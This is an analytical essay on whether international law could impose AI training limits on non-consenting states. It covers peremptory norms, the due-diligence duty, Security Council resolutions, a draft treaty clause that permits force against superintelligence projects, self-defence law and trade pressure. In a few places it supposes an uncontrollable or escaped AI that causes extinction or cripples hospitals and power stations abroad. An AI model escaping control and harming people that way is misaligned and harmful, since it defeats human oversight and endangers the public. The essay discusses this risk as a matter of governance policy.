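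A limit on AI training would be hard to establish as a peremptory norm without the main AI powers, though people who expect uncontrolled AI to kill everyone may think it deserves that status. The International Law Commission requires acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states, and a majority without those powers would be hard to call representative on this subject. Peremptory status would also be nearly useless for a training threshold, because governments expect to revise the number and only another peremptory norm can modify a peremptory norm.

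### Antarctica and regimes valid for all states

Some lawyers argue that certain treaties, which they call objective regimes, bind everyone because they settle the status of a place in the general interest. The usual test case is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Twelve states negotiated it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven countries that claimed Antarctic territory. They banned military activity and nuclear explosions there and set aside their disputes over the claims. Article X addresses the conduct of outsiders, but only by placing a duty on the parties, each of which must make appropriate efforts to see that "no one" acts against the treaty's principles.

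The Antarctic Treaty has since grown to more than 50 parties, and no outside state has challenged it by building a military base in Antarctica. This doesn't show that the treaty binds non-parties, because few of them had any reason to build one. Some non-parties openly rejected the arrangement. From 1983 Malaysia led a UN campaign against letting a small group of states manage Antarctica on the world's behalf, though it joined the treaty in 2011.

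In 1964, when the International Law Commission was drafting the Vienna Convention, Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the text, proposed a special rule for objective regimes. A state that did not object within a set period would count as having accepted the regime. The commission dropped the idea because it seemed unlikely to win general acceptance, and left such treaties to the ordinary rules on consent and custom. Many lawyers therefore attribute the Antarctic Treaty's wider influence to custom, or to the acquiescence of states that had little at stake, rather than to any power of the parties to legislate for others.

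Waldock's rule would have done little to impose a training limit on non-parties anyway. It applied only if the states with authority over the territory concerned had joined the treaty or consented to it. A data centre in Texas is on American territory, so the United States would have had to agree.

In a 1949 opinion, the ICJ held that the fifty states that founded the UN could create an organisation whose legal existence even non-members had to recognise. An AI agency founded by most of the world's states might claim the same recognition. If the United States did not join, the agency's inspectors would still need American permission to enter a data centre in Texas.

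### The duty to prevent serious harm to other states

States already have a customary duty to take care that activities under their control do not cause serious harm abroad. It developed from cases such as Trail Smelter, in which fumes from a Canadian metal works damaged farmland and forests in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may allow the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The ICJ applied a related principle outside environmental law in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships.

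The duty to prevent harm requires due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts rather than guaranteed success. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles set out what this involves for hazardous activities, covering both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of significant harm. The government of the state where the activity takes place must assess the risk, require prior authorisation, and notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. If the consultations fail, it may still allow the activity, though it must take those states' interests into account. The articles are not a treaty, and not every detail in them is customary law.

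The duty has gained far more attention since the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. The court unanimously held that customary international law also requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, with a "stringent" standard of due diligence. It rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties alone governed the subject. Governments must therefore regulate private companies whose emissions contribute to the harm, even though no company or country causes it alone.

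The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the customary obligations are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties, and noted that this is relevant to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The court added that a non-party might meet its obligations by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. If it did not cooperate, it would bear the full burden of showing that its policies complied with custom. *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so a state can complain of a breach without proving that it suffered damage.

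### Whether the duty covers dangerous training runs

There is a good case that the duty extends to AI. The Albanian mines had nothing to do with pollution, and the feared loss of control over AI fits the commission's category of low-probability disasters fairly well. A government can also supervise a few very large data centres more easily than millions of cars and boilers. In October 2025, Talita Dias argued in the American online journal Just Security that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they allow AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to be developed on their territory. The duty would cover harm to people and companies abroad as well as to foreign governments.

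Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible, and on the right to life, which can require governments to protect people from private threats. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, but concede that lawyers still debate what it requires and that there is no scientific consensus on the danger.

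The main treaty protecting the right to life, the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds the United States, but China has signed it without ratifying it, so a right-to-life argument against China would have to rely on customary international law. The United States denies that the covenant protects people outside its territory. This objection matters less for extinction than for most dangers, because extinction would also kill everyone in the United States.

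Sceptics can reply that governments had accepted decades of scientific assessments of climate change before the climate opinion. Frontier AI has no comparable body of agreed findings, and experts disagree about whether a disaster is likely and what would prevent it. Governments have also resisted a similar duty for computer networks. The United Kingdom stated in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. The law also has not settled who would pay for AI damage across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines possible models from other fields, such as nuclear liability and compensation for vaccine injuries, and finds structural limits on how far they could apply to AI.

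The objection that training a model harms nobody until someone uses or steals it, or it escapes control, is the weakest of these, because a duty of prevention has to apply before the harm occurs. A government that let a company carelessly build a dam above a foreign town, for example, could hardly wait for a flood before acting. The uncertainty about the evidence is a more serious objection because it affects how much a government must do. A state that tests its models and finds nothing alarming can plausibly claim to have done enough.

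A government's knowledge of the risk therefore matters, and public warnings make it harder to claim ignorance. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the development of powerful systems, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). Four days later, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), published in Just Security, proposed that lawyers respond with urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. The proposal creates no obligation for anyone, but if a disaster followed, Amodei's warning would be evidence that governments had known of the risk.

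### A duty of care without a number

If the duty of care covers training, a government should at least know which very large runs are under way in its territory, make developers assess the dangers, protect the resulting models from theft, and be able to stop a run that goes wrong. If its own experts concluded that a run had a serious chance of producing an uncontrollable system, reasonable care could mean forbidding that run. The duty would not require the government to set a threshold for training compute, or determine whether a threshold should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

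It would also be hard to enforce. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. A majority of the General Assembly can, however, request an advisory opinion, and no state has a veto. In 1994 the assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to request one on nuclear weapons. It could also ask what states with frontier developers owe to everyone else, though the answer would not be binding. Guzman judged custom, peremptory norms and the Security Council too weak to overcome the requirement of consent. He wanted international law to rely more on non-binding guidance from tribunals and international organisations, with stronger expectations that states follow it.

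A widely accepted threshold could influence such an opinion. In the climate case, the ICJ used the treaties as a guide to what due diligence requires, even from non-parties. Suppose 150 states had banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and a non-party allowed one of 10²⁷. If the court reasoned the same way, the non-party would have to show that its safeguards adequately protected other countries, but exceeding the threshold would not in itself be illegal. A careless run of 10²⁵ FLOP could still breach the duty of care, even though it is below the treaty's limit.

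## The Security Council and the use of force

The UN Security Council could turn a loose duty of care into a fixed limit for nearly every state. All 193 UN members promise in Article 25 of the UN Charter to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. A state that refuses to join a training treaty is still a party to the Charter, so the Council could order it to observe the treaty's limit. Helfer cites such resolutions as the first and most obvious example of international law made without the consent of the states it binds. However, either of the two leading AI powers can veto them.

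### How the Council gives binding orders

The Council must first find, under Article 39 of the Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. If enough members believed in the danger, a similar finding about uncontrollable AI would not require a much broader reading.

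The Council can then use its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as trade sanctions, and Article 42 covers military action. To make clear that a resolution is binding, drafters usually write that the Council is acting under Chapter VII and that it "decides" what states shall do. In March 2024 the Council instead "demanded" a ceasefire in Gaza, without mentioning Chapter VII. The United States, which had abstained, called the resolution non-binding, while China and others said it was binding.

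A binding decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no opposing vote from any of the five permanent members. An abstention does not count as a veto.

| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
| 9 for, 6 abstaining | Adopted, even if all five permanent members abstained |
| 13 for, United States and China abstaining | Adopted, and binds both of them |
| 8 for, 7 abstaining | Fails for lack of votes |
| 14 for, 1 permanent member against | Vetoed |

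Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, so a government could not refuse to shut down an illegal training run on the ground that an investment treaty protected the data centre's foreign owner.

### Laws for every state

For most of its history the Council used these powers on particular conflicts, as when it imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (Marschik 2005) dates the change to resolution 1373, which created general duties with no link to a specific territory. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks. It obliges every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists shelter, and it has no end date. Much of the text came from a 1999 treaty that was not yet in force, because only four states had ratified it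 and it needed 22. The resolution made most of that treaty's content binding on every state.

The Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, again unanimously. It forbids states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass laws and control exports to prevent this. Talmon (2005) recounts in *The Security Council as World Legislature* that the Council's president that month called the plan "the first major step" towards legislating for the rest of the UN's members. Costa Rica's delegate had already described resolution 1373 as legislation for the rest of the international community.

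India responded to the Council's new lawmaking role by announcing that it would not accept outside rules on matters that belonged to its parliament. Critics also objected that fifteen states were writing laws for everyone else, and that any of the five permanent members could block a law that would burden it. Resolution 1540, for example, concerns terrorists' access to weapons but leaves the permanent members' nuclear arsenals alone. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which made it easier for governments to use their new laws against political opponents.

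Other lawyers defended the practice. Talmon thought the Charter allowed the Council to legislate as long as it kept to threats to the peace, and Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, argues at greater length that the practice is legitimate. The main check may be political. According to IILJ's *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2006), states can ignore the Council if it stretches its powers beyond credibility. Courts can also resist the Council, as in 2008, when the European Union's highest court annulled an EU measure that froze a Saudi businessman's assets on the Council's orders, because he had had no fair chance to contest the evidence.

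The reporting record is better than these objections might suggest. All 191 UN members at the time sent the Council's counter-terrorism committee a first report on resolution 1373, though many fell behind in later rounds. Reports on resolution 1540 came in more slowly. They were due within six months, but two years after the vote 62 states had sent nothing. By 2022, about 185 of 193 states had reported at least once.

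The Council can learn from a state's report which laws the state has passed, but much less about whether anyone enforces them. The committee for resolution 1540 cannot punish a state with weak laws, and spends much of its effort matching governments with others that offer help. Some late reporters were poor countries with little dangerous material and few officials available. Similar gaps would matter less for a training limit, since only a few states have data centres large enough for a training run that would exceed it.

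### A resolution on training runs

Suppose the United States and China had agreed on a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and wanted it to apply everywhere. A resolution modelled on 1373 and 1540 could contain four main provisions:

1. The Council finds that uncontrolled frontier training threatens international peace and security.
2. Every state must prohibit training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in its territory and punish violations.
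3. Every state must register large clusters of AI chips and control their export.
4. A committee collects reports and advises the Council on changing the threshold.

A resolution on frontier AI training could not copy resolution 1540's focus on non-state actors. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under a state's lawful authority. Private companies carry out most frontier training, and a government could take them outside this definition by licensing their training runs. The new resolution would therefore have to restrict governments as well as companies, which the permanent members avoided doing in 2004.

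With American and Chinese support, the resolution would need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or the United Kingdom. Russia told the Council in September 2026 that states should set their own controls, so it might demand large concessions. France and the United Kingdom both have AI companies that hope to reach the frontier. Still, this is the most realistic way to use the Council. A single vote would solve the participation deficit for nearly every country, including any that later built large data centres.

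The United States and China could each veto the resolution, though either might let it pass by abstaining. In 2005 the United States opposed the International Criminal Court but wanted the atrocities in Darfur prosecuted. It abstained when the Council referred them to the court, after securing an exemption for personnel serving in Sudan from states that, like the United States, had not joined the court. A comparable exemption for American AI companies would leave most of the world's AI computing capacity outside the limit.

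When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend, but not order, collective measures by a two-thirds majority, under a procedure it created in 1950.

A permanent member can also veto the repeal of a resolution, a power lawyers call the reverse veto. A training limit with no end date would therefore be very hard to abolish, and equally hard to tighten as training methods improved.

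The Council worked around this problem in 2015, when it lifted its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal but let any participant in the deal start the process of restoring them by reporting a serious breach. The sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. A resolution on AI training could apply the same mechanism to a schedule of falling thresholds, so that any permanent member could secure each reduction by vetoing attempts to stop it.

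Britain, France and Germany used the Iranian procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China said the sanctions' return was legally invalid and refused to treat them as binding. If two permanent members rejected a scheduled reduction in the same way, the Council could do little about it.

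### The Baruch Plan

The United States itself proposed an exception to the veto in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In January that year, the General Assembly had created a UN Atomic Energy Commission made up of Canada and the Council's then eleven members. An American committee led by Dean Acheson, with advisers under David Lilienthal, recommended that an international authority run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, because inspectors alone could not reliably police national programmes. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added punishments for violations and insisted that no state could veto them.

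Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for international control of atomic energy on 14 June 1946. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. States would face swift and certain punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. The permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto on other subjects but could not use it to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only in stages and once the controls were working.

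Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

The commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not bind anyone, since the commission could only send recommendations to the Security Council, and the plan also needed a treaty that the Soviet Union would have to ratify. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November by 40 votes to 6, again without legal effect. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

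The veto clause was only one reason for the plan's failure. The plan would have required the Soviet government to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet government also expected to lose most votes in the UN, where the United States had many more allies. Acheson and Lilienthal thought the clause a needless provocation, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might well have refused the plan even without the clause.

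Baruch could offer to give up the veto partly because the United States expected to be in the majority. A government that leads in AI today could not count on being in the majority, especially in a vote on its own companies.

Baruch's team also looked for a way to act if the Council did nothing. An American memorandum of July 1946 suggested that the treaty define an "armed attack" to include some steps that precede the use of an atomic bomb. States could then respond in self-defence without a Council vote. The commission's report also noted that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence. MIRI's researchers rely on a similar argument in both their draft treaties.

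### Protective Actions

Article XII of the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues lets parties use force to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence. It calls such measures "Protective Actions".

| Question | Answer in Article XII |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any party, with no prior vote |
| Against whom? | Any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined |
| On what grounds? | Credible evidence of prohibited work aimed at superintelligence, already under way or imminently intended |
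| What must come first? | Steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies |
| By what means? | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on hardware and facilities |
| Within what limits? | Force must be necessary and proportionate, and must not serve conquest or regime change |
| When must it stop? | When the coalition certifies that the work has ended, the chips are surrendered or destroyed, or the acting party decides the threat has passed |
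| Who reviews it? | The Executive Council, afterwards |

The acting party must also publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat a measured action as aggression. According to MIRI, they do not have to take part in enforcement against outsiders, but they must assist or at least not impede reasonable measures. An ally of the target could therefore face conflicting obligations if a defence treaty required it to help repel an attack.

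Review after the event is a weak safeguard because nobody can undo an airstrike. It is weaker still in the US–China draft, where either of the two council members could block criticism of its own strike. Under Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the fifteen-member council could find against the attacker, and the council would report to the conference of all parties.

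The exception for emergencies could also become the norm. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's threshold for a ban, in about 29 days. A state that found the cluster halfway through would have about two weeks to decide how to respond, and sanctions usually take much longer than that to change a government's behaviour. Once the run ended, its operators could copy the model to other sites, so destroying the original data centre would achieve much less.

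### Whether a training run can justify self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another. The two accepted exceptions are force that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence, arguing that the scale and speed of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments take this to mean that an attack must already have begun. Many others accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means,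 and no moment for deliberation". Article 51 also requires states to report to the Council any action they take in self-defence.

A broader view of imminence would help the drafters. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that lawyers also consider how likely and how large an attack would be, and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. If a training run could produce a system that kills everyone, the harm would be as large as possible, and the last chance to stop it might come long before anyone was in visible danger.

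Even this broader test assumes that someone is planning an attack. A government that allows a reckless training run normally wants a useful product or a strategic advantage, and does not want the system to escape. The danger resembles a catastrophic accident, to which the law of self-defence does not easily apply. States can sometimes plead necessity for an otherwise illegal act that averts a grave peril, but the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility exclude this plea for breaches of peremptory norms, which include the ban on aggression.

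Sabotage that falls short of force has a better legal basis. A state may take proportionate, non-forcible countermeasures against another state that has broken an obligation towards it. A non-party cannot break the training treaty, but it might breach its duty under customary international law to prevent serious harm abroad. A cyber operation that temporarily disabled a dangerous training run could then be lawful, although one that wrecked the data centre would probably count as force.

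In *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026), Future of Citizenship asked what international law says about using force to stop rogue AI. A system that has already gone rogue raises a different legal problem from a training run that might produce one. If an escaped system were crippling hospitals and power stations abroad, the victims could argue that an armed attack was under way. The United States and several other countries claim a right to strike armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them, as they did against Islamic State in Syria. Extending this disputed doctrine to software would be new, but there would be an actual attack to respond to, unlike with a training run.

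### Why parties cannot waive an outsider's protection

States can consent to force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, though lawyers disagree about whether the union would also need the Security Council's approval. A party to MIRI's draft might similarly accept the risk of a strike on its own data centres. If it lawfully withdrew, it could argue that its consent had ended too.

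A non-party has given no such consent. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the parties' agreement cannot take away its rights, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, their duty not to attack it prevails over the training treaty. Their promise not to regard a strike as aggression applies only among themselves. Even if 190 states had ratified the treaty, the non-party could still defend itself, ask its allies for help and claim compensation.

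The drafters write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that they are "not well-versed in international law". In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for a willingness to bomb rogue data centres. He has agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent for striking a state that had not signed. But the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

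### The strikes on Iran

Scher and colleagues cite a more recent precedent, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later, bombing three sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Israel said that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon and that this was the last chance to stop it. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel.

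Many international lawyers thought the strikes were illegal. Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence agencies had reported in March that they did not believe it was building one. On this view, a hostile state's ability to make a bomb does not mean that an attack is imminent. Defenders of the strikes argued that Israel did not have to show that a new attack was imminent, because it and Iran were already in an armed conflict, having exchanged missiles and airstrikes in 2024. Critics replied that the exchange had ended months earlier.

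A strike on a data centre would be harder to defend with either argument. Iran's leaders had long called for Israel's destruction, whereas a country training an AI model may be on good terms with everyone, and there would usually be no earlier fighting to cite. The threat of extinction would strengthen the moral case, but only for governments that believed the prediction.

The other precedents Scher and colleagues give are of uneven value. The Security Council's sanctions on Iran were lawful because the Council ordered them. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was a covert operation that no government has officially acknowledged. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, American and British aircraft bombed it without a new authorisation from the Council, and Russia and China condemned the strikes. These cases show that states sometimes use force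 to stop a dangerous technology, but they don't show that the law permits it.

### Saying it openly, and the danger of escalation

Scher and colleagues considered leaving force out of the text, as arms-control treaties usually do. They included it because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and a government is easier to deter if it knows exactly what would provoke a strike. An explicit clause also let them add limits, which an unspoken threat would lack. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky makes a related argument for lawful force that is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

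Leaving the use of force out of the treaty would not make states peaceful. A government that believed a foreign training run would kill its whole population would try to stop it whatever the treaty said. But an aggressor could cite a clause on the use of force as a pretext, and the clause would give governments outside the treaty good reason to see its members as a military threat.

In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher points out that a misaligned superintelligence would also kill the people who built it. A government convinced of this would need little deterring, so the threat of force is mainly for governments that are not convinced. Those governments would see a strike as an unprovoked attack on a valuable industry.

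A state might also strike an innocent site by mistake. Suppose non-party states have 1,000 large data centres, two of which are secretly carrying out forbidden runs. If intelligence agencies identify 95% of forbidden runs but wrongly suspect 1% of innocent sites, they would expect to flag about two guilty sites and ten innocent ones. A strike on a flagged site would then have only a 16% chance of hitting a forbidden run. Further investigation would improve those odds, but non-parties would have no duty to admit inspectors, and the acting state might have only days to act.

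Force can also make a programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes, and inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq began a larger secret weapons programme, according to research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. A government whose data centre had been bombed might likewise spread its remaining chips among hidden sites.

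A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state such as the United States or China could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, so few governments would believe a threat to carry one out. A threat against a small state would be more credible, but small states depend on imported chips, which suppliers could refuse to sell long before anyone had to consider an airstrike.

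## Denying chips, trade and market access to non-parties

A state that stays outside a training treaty has no duty to obey its limit, but it usually has little claim on members' chips or markets either. If members can make staying out worse than joining, the outsider has a reason to ratify voluntarily. This leaves the consent rule formally intact and requires no threat of airstrikes on data centres. However, the pressure depends on how much the outsider needs the members. A coalition that makes the world's chips has great power over a country that imports them, and much less over one that makes its own.

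### The price of staying out

A state that considers only its own interests will join if

G ≤ L + p × S

G is what the state expects to gain from training above the limit, after allowing for the danger to itself. L is what it loses when it is denied access to things such as chips that its hospitals and businesses need. S is the cost of further sanctions, such as tariffs, and p is the probability that the coalition imposes them. The figures in the table are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

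| State | G | L | p × S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with no AI developers | 1 | 5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Joins, since 1 is less than 7 |
| Middle-sized country with AI ambitions | 25 | 12 | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | Refuses, since 25 is more than 20 |
| Superpower | 300 | 60 | 0.2 × 200 = 40 | Refuses, since 300 is more than 100 |

The coalition could get the middle-sized country to join by making sanctions more certain. If p rose to 0.9, the country would lose 26.4 by refusing, and it would join. Chip denial can also reduce G. If the country had only a 20% chance of completing a large training run without imported chips, G would fall from 25 to 5, and the country would join even if nobody imposed sanctions.

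A tariff on a non-party's cars would make refusing to join more expensive, but it would not reduce the country's ability to train frontier AI. Denying it chips may stop the training even if its government never changes its mind. This difference matters most to people who fear a single uncontrollable system.

Governments rarely reason this neatly. Nobody knows what a military lead in AI is worth, and a proud government may accept large losses rather than yield to foreign pressure. The condition also assumes that a state regains access by joining. If it expects the coalition to withhold chips anyway, the threat of losing them gives it no reason to join.

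### Why agreements without penalties stay small or shallow

The economist Scott Barrett studied self-enforcing treaties, which last only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. He found that stable agreements on global public goods tend to have few members, and that very few treaties make countries do much more than they would have done alone. Those that succeed use penalties outside the agreement's own subject, such as trade restrictions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) uses the term "small coalition paradox" for the tendency of coalitions either to be small or to require little of their members.

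A simple model shows where it comes from. Suppose all countries are identical, each unit of restraint by any country gives every country a benefit of 1, and exercising *a* units of restraint costs a country *a*²/2. A country acting alone chooses one unit, since any more would cost it more than it gained. A coalition of *m* countries takes account of the benefit to all its members, so each member chooses *m* units. Each member then gets a benefit of *m*² from the coalition's restraint, at a cost of *m*²/2. If one member leaves, the others cut back to *m* − 1 units each, and the leaver goes back to one unit while still benefiting from their restraint.

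| Members | Net gain from staying: *m*²/2 | Net gain from leaving: (*m* − 1)² + ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

In a coalition of four, each member does better by leaving, so coalitions stop at two or three members however many countries there are. As more countries join, the agreement requires more of each member, and the gain from leaving grows faster than the gain from staying. Nordhaus calculates that ten identical countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth of the efficient level, compared with a tenth if there were no cooperation.

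The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose for the United States and China is about the size Barrett's model predicts. But the model assumes cumulative benefits, and states cannot free-ride on a benefit that is all-or-nothing. Barrett's pessimism therefore applies fully only to states that see frontier AI as an ordinary risk, which are also the states a coalition would most need to pressure.

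### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed to escape the paradox with a club whose members penalise outsiders. Each member keeps its domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax or tradable permits. Members also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so it does not matter which goods it falls on. Many economists had preferred a tariff based on the carbon content of each product, but that would miss most emissions. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

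In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

He then modelled 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined a club without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all of them. At $50, a tariff of 5% secured more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10%, the highest he tested. With moderate tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 club, because so few regions joined it.

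This failure occurs because the cost of joining rises steeply as the club demands more, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. A modest demand, such as reporting large training runs, resembles the $25 club. A ban on frontier training would require American and Chinese companies to give up their main business, and a small tariff would be unlikely to outweigh that loss. Nordhaus also did not model a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic, and warned that such a threshold would raise different problems for club design.

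His results depend on a treaty that forbids outsiders to retaliate. In the American example, trade effects make joining worth $52.3 billion more to the United States. Much of this is profit from its tariffs on the remaining outsiders. That profit would shrink as they joined and could disappear in a trade war. Iverson (2024) modelled a less demanding version in which second-tier countries escape tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. The stable first tier contained only the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieved about a third of the efficient reduction in emissions.

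Countries that impose a small tariff also tend to profit from it, so they have little reason to lift it. Refusing to sell chips, by contrast, loses the seller revenue, and each supplier may hope that the others will enforce the embargo while it makes an exception for a good customer.

### Waiting for enough members

A penalty is weak when few states impose it, and being among the first to impose it can be expensive. A minimum-participation clause addresses both problems by preventing the treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed 11 ratifications from states that accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

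In the earlier example of ten equal states with cumulative benefits, a state that stops loses 3 and gains 1 in return, so refusing leaves it 2 better off. If members cut off trade with non-members, and each lost trading partner sets a state back 0.5, then a state that joins loses 0.5 for each remaining outsider, while a state that refuses loses 0.5 for each member.

| Other states in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of refusing |
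|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4.5 |

A state does better to stay out until seven others have joined, after which every remaining state wants to join. If the treaty takes effect only once eight states have ratified, each of them has seven partners from the start and no reason to leave. A government that ratifies early risks nothing while it waits for the others. Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol worked in much the same way.

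The clause can also create a hold-out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not take effect until industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. Once the United States had refused, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. The European Union agreed in May 2004 to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Russia ratified Kyoto that autumn.

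A training treaty might instead base its threshold for entry into force on shares of computing capacity. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, an 80% threshold would require ratification by the United States but not China, and a 90% threshold would require both. A much lower threshold would let the treaty take effect without the United States, but its members would then have little computing capacity to restrain.

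### Fridges, ships, fish and banks

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of trade pressure in a treaty. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, then to stop exporting CFCs to them, and later to refuse their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that showed they complied with the controls were exempt. A country that stayed out would have lost its suppliers and customers, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

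It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved. The usual example of its effect is South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars and joined in 1992. But China and India joined only after the richer parties promised in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply. Substitutes made joining cheap for most governments, and the parties agreed to the trade ban before many companies had much to lose from it.

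Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the shipping treaty, requires parties to apply its rules to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to give them "no more favourable treatment". A port inspector can therefore detain a ship for breaking a rule that the ship's home country never accepted. The legal basis is the port state's authority over its own harbours, so the treaty does not have to bind the non-party.

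Parties to a training treaty could likewise ban anyone from selling or offering a model trained with more computation than the limit allows, wherever it was trained. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. If half of the middle-sized country's expected gain of 25 came from sales to parties, such a rule would reduce G to 12.5 and the country would join. The rule would not affect a model that a government kept for its own military or intelligence services. Inspectors would also have to establish how much computation a foreign developer had used, which is far harder than examining a ship in port. And anyone can copy a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces.

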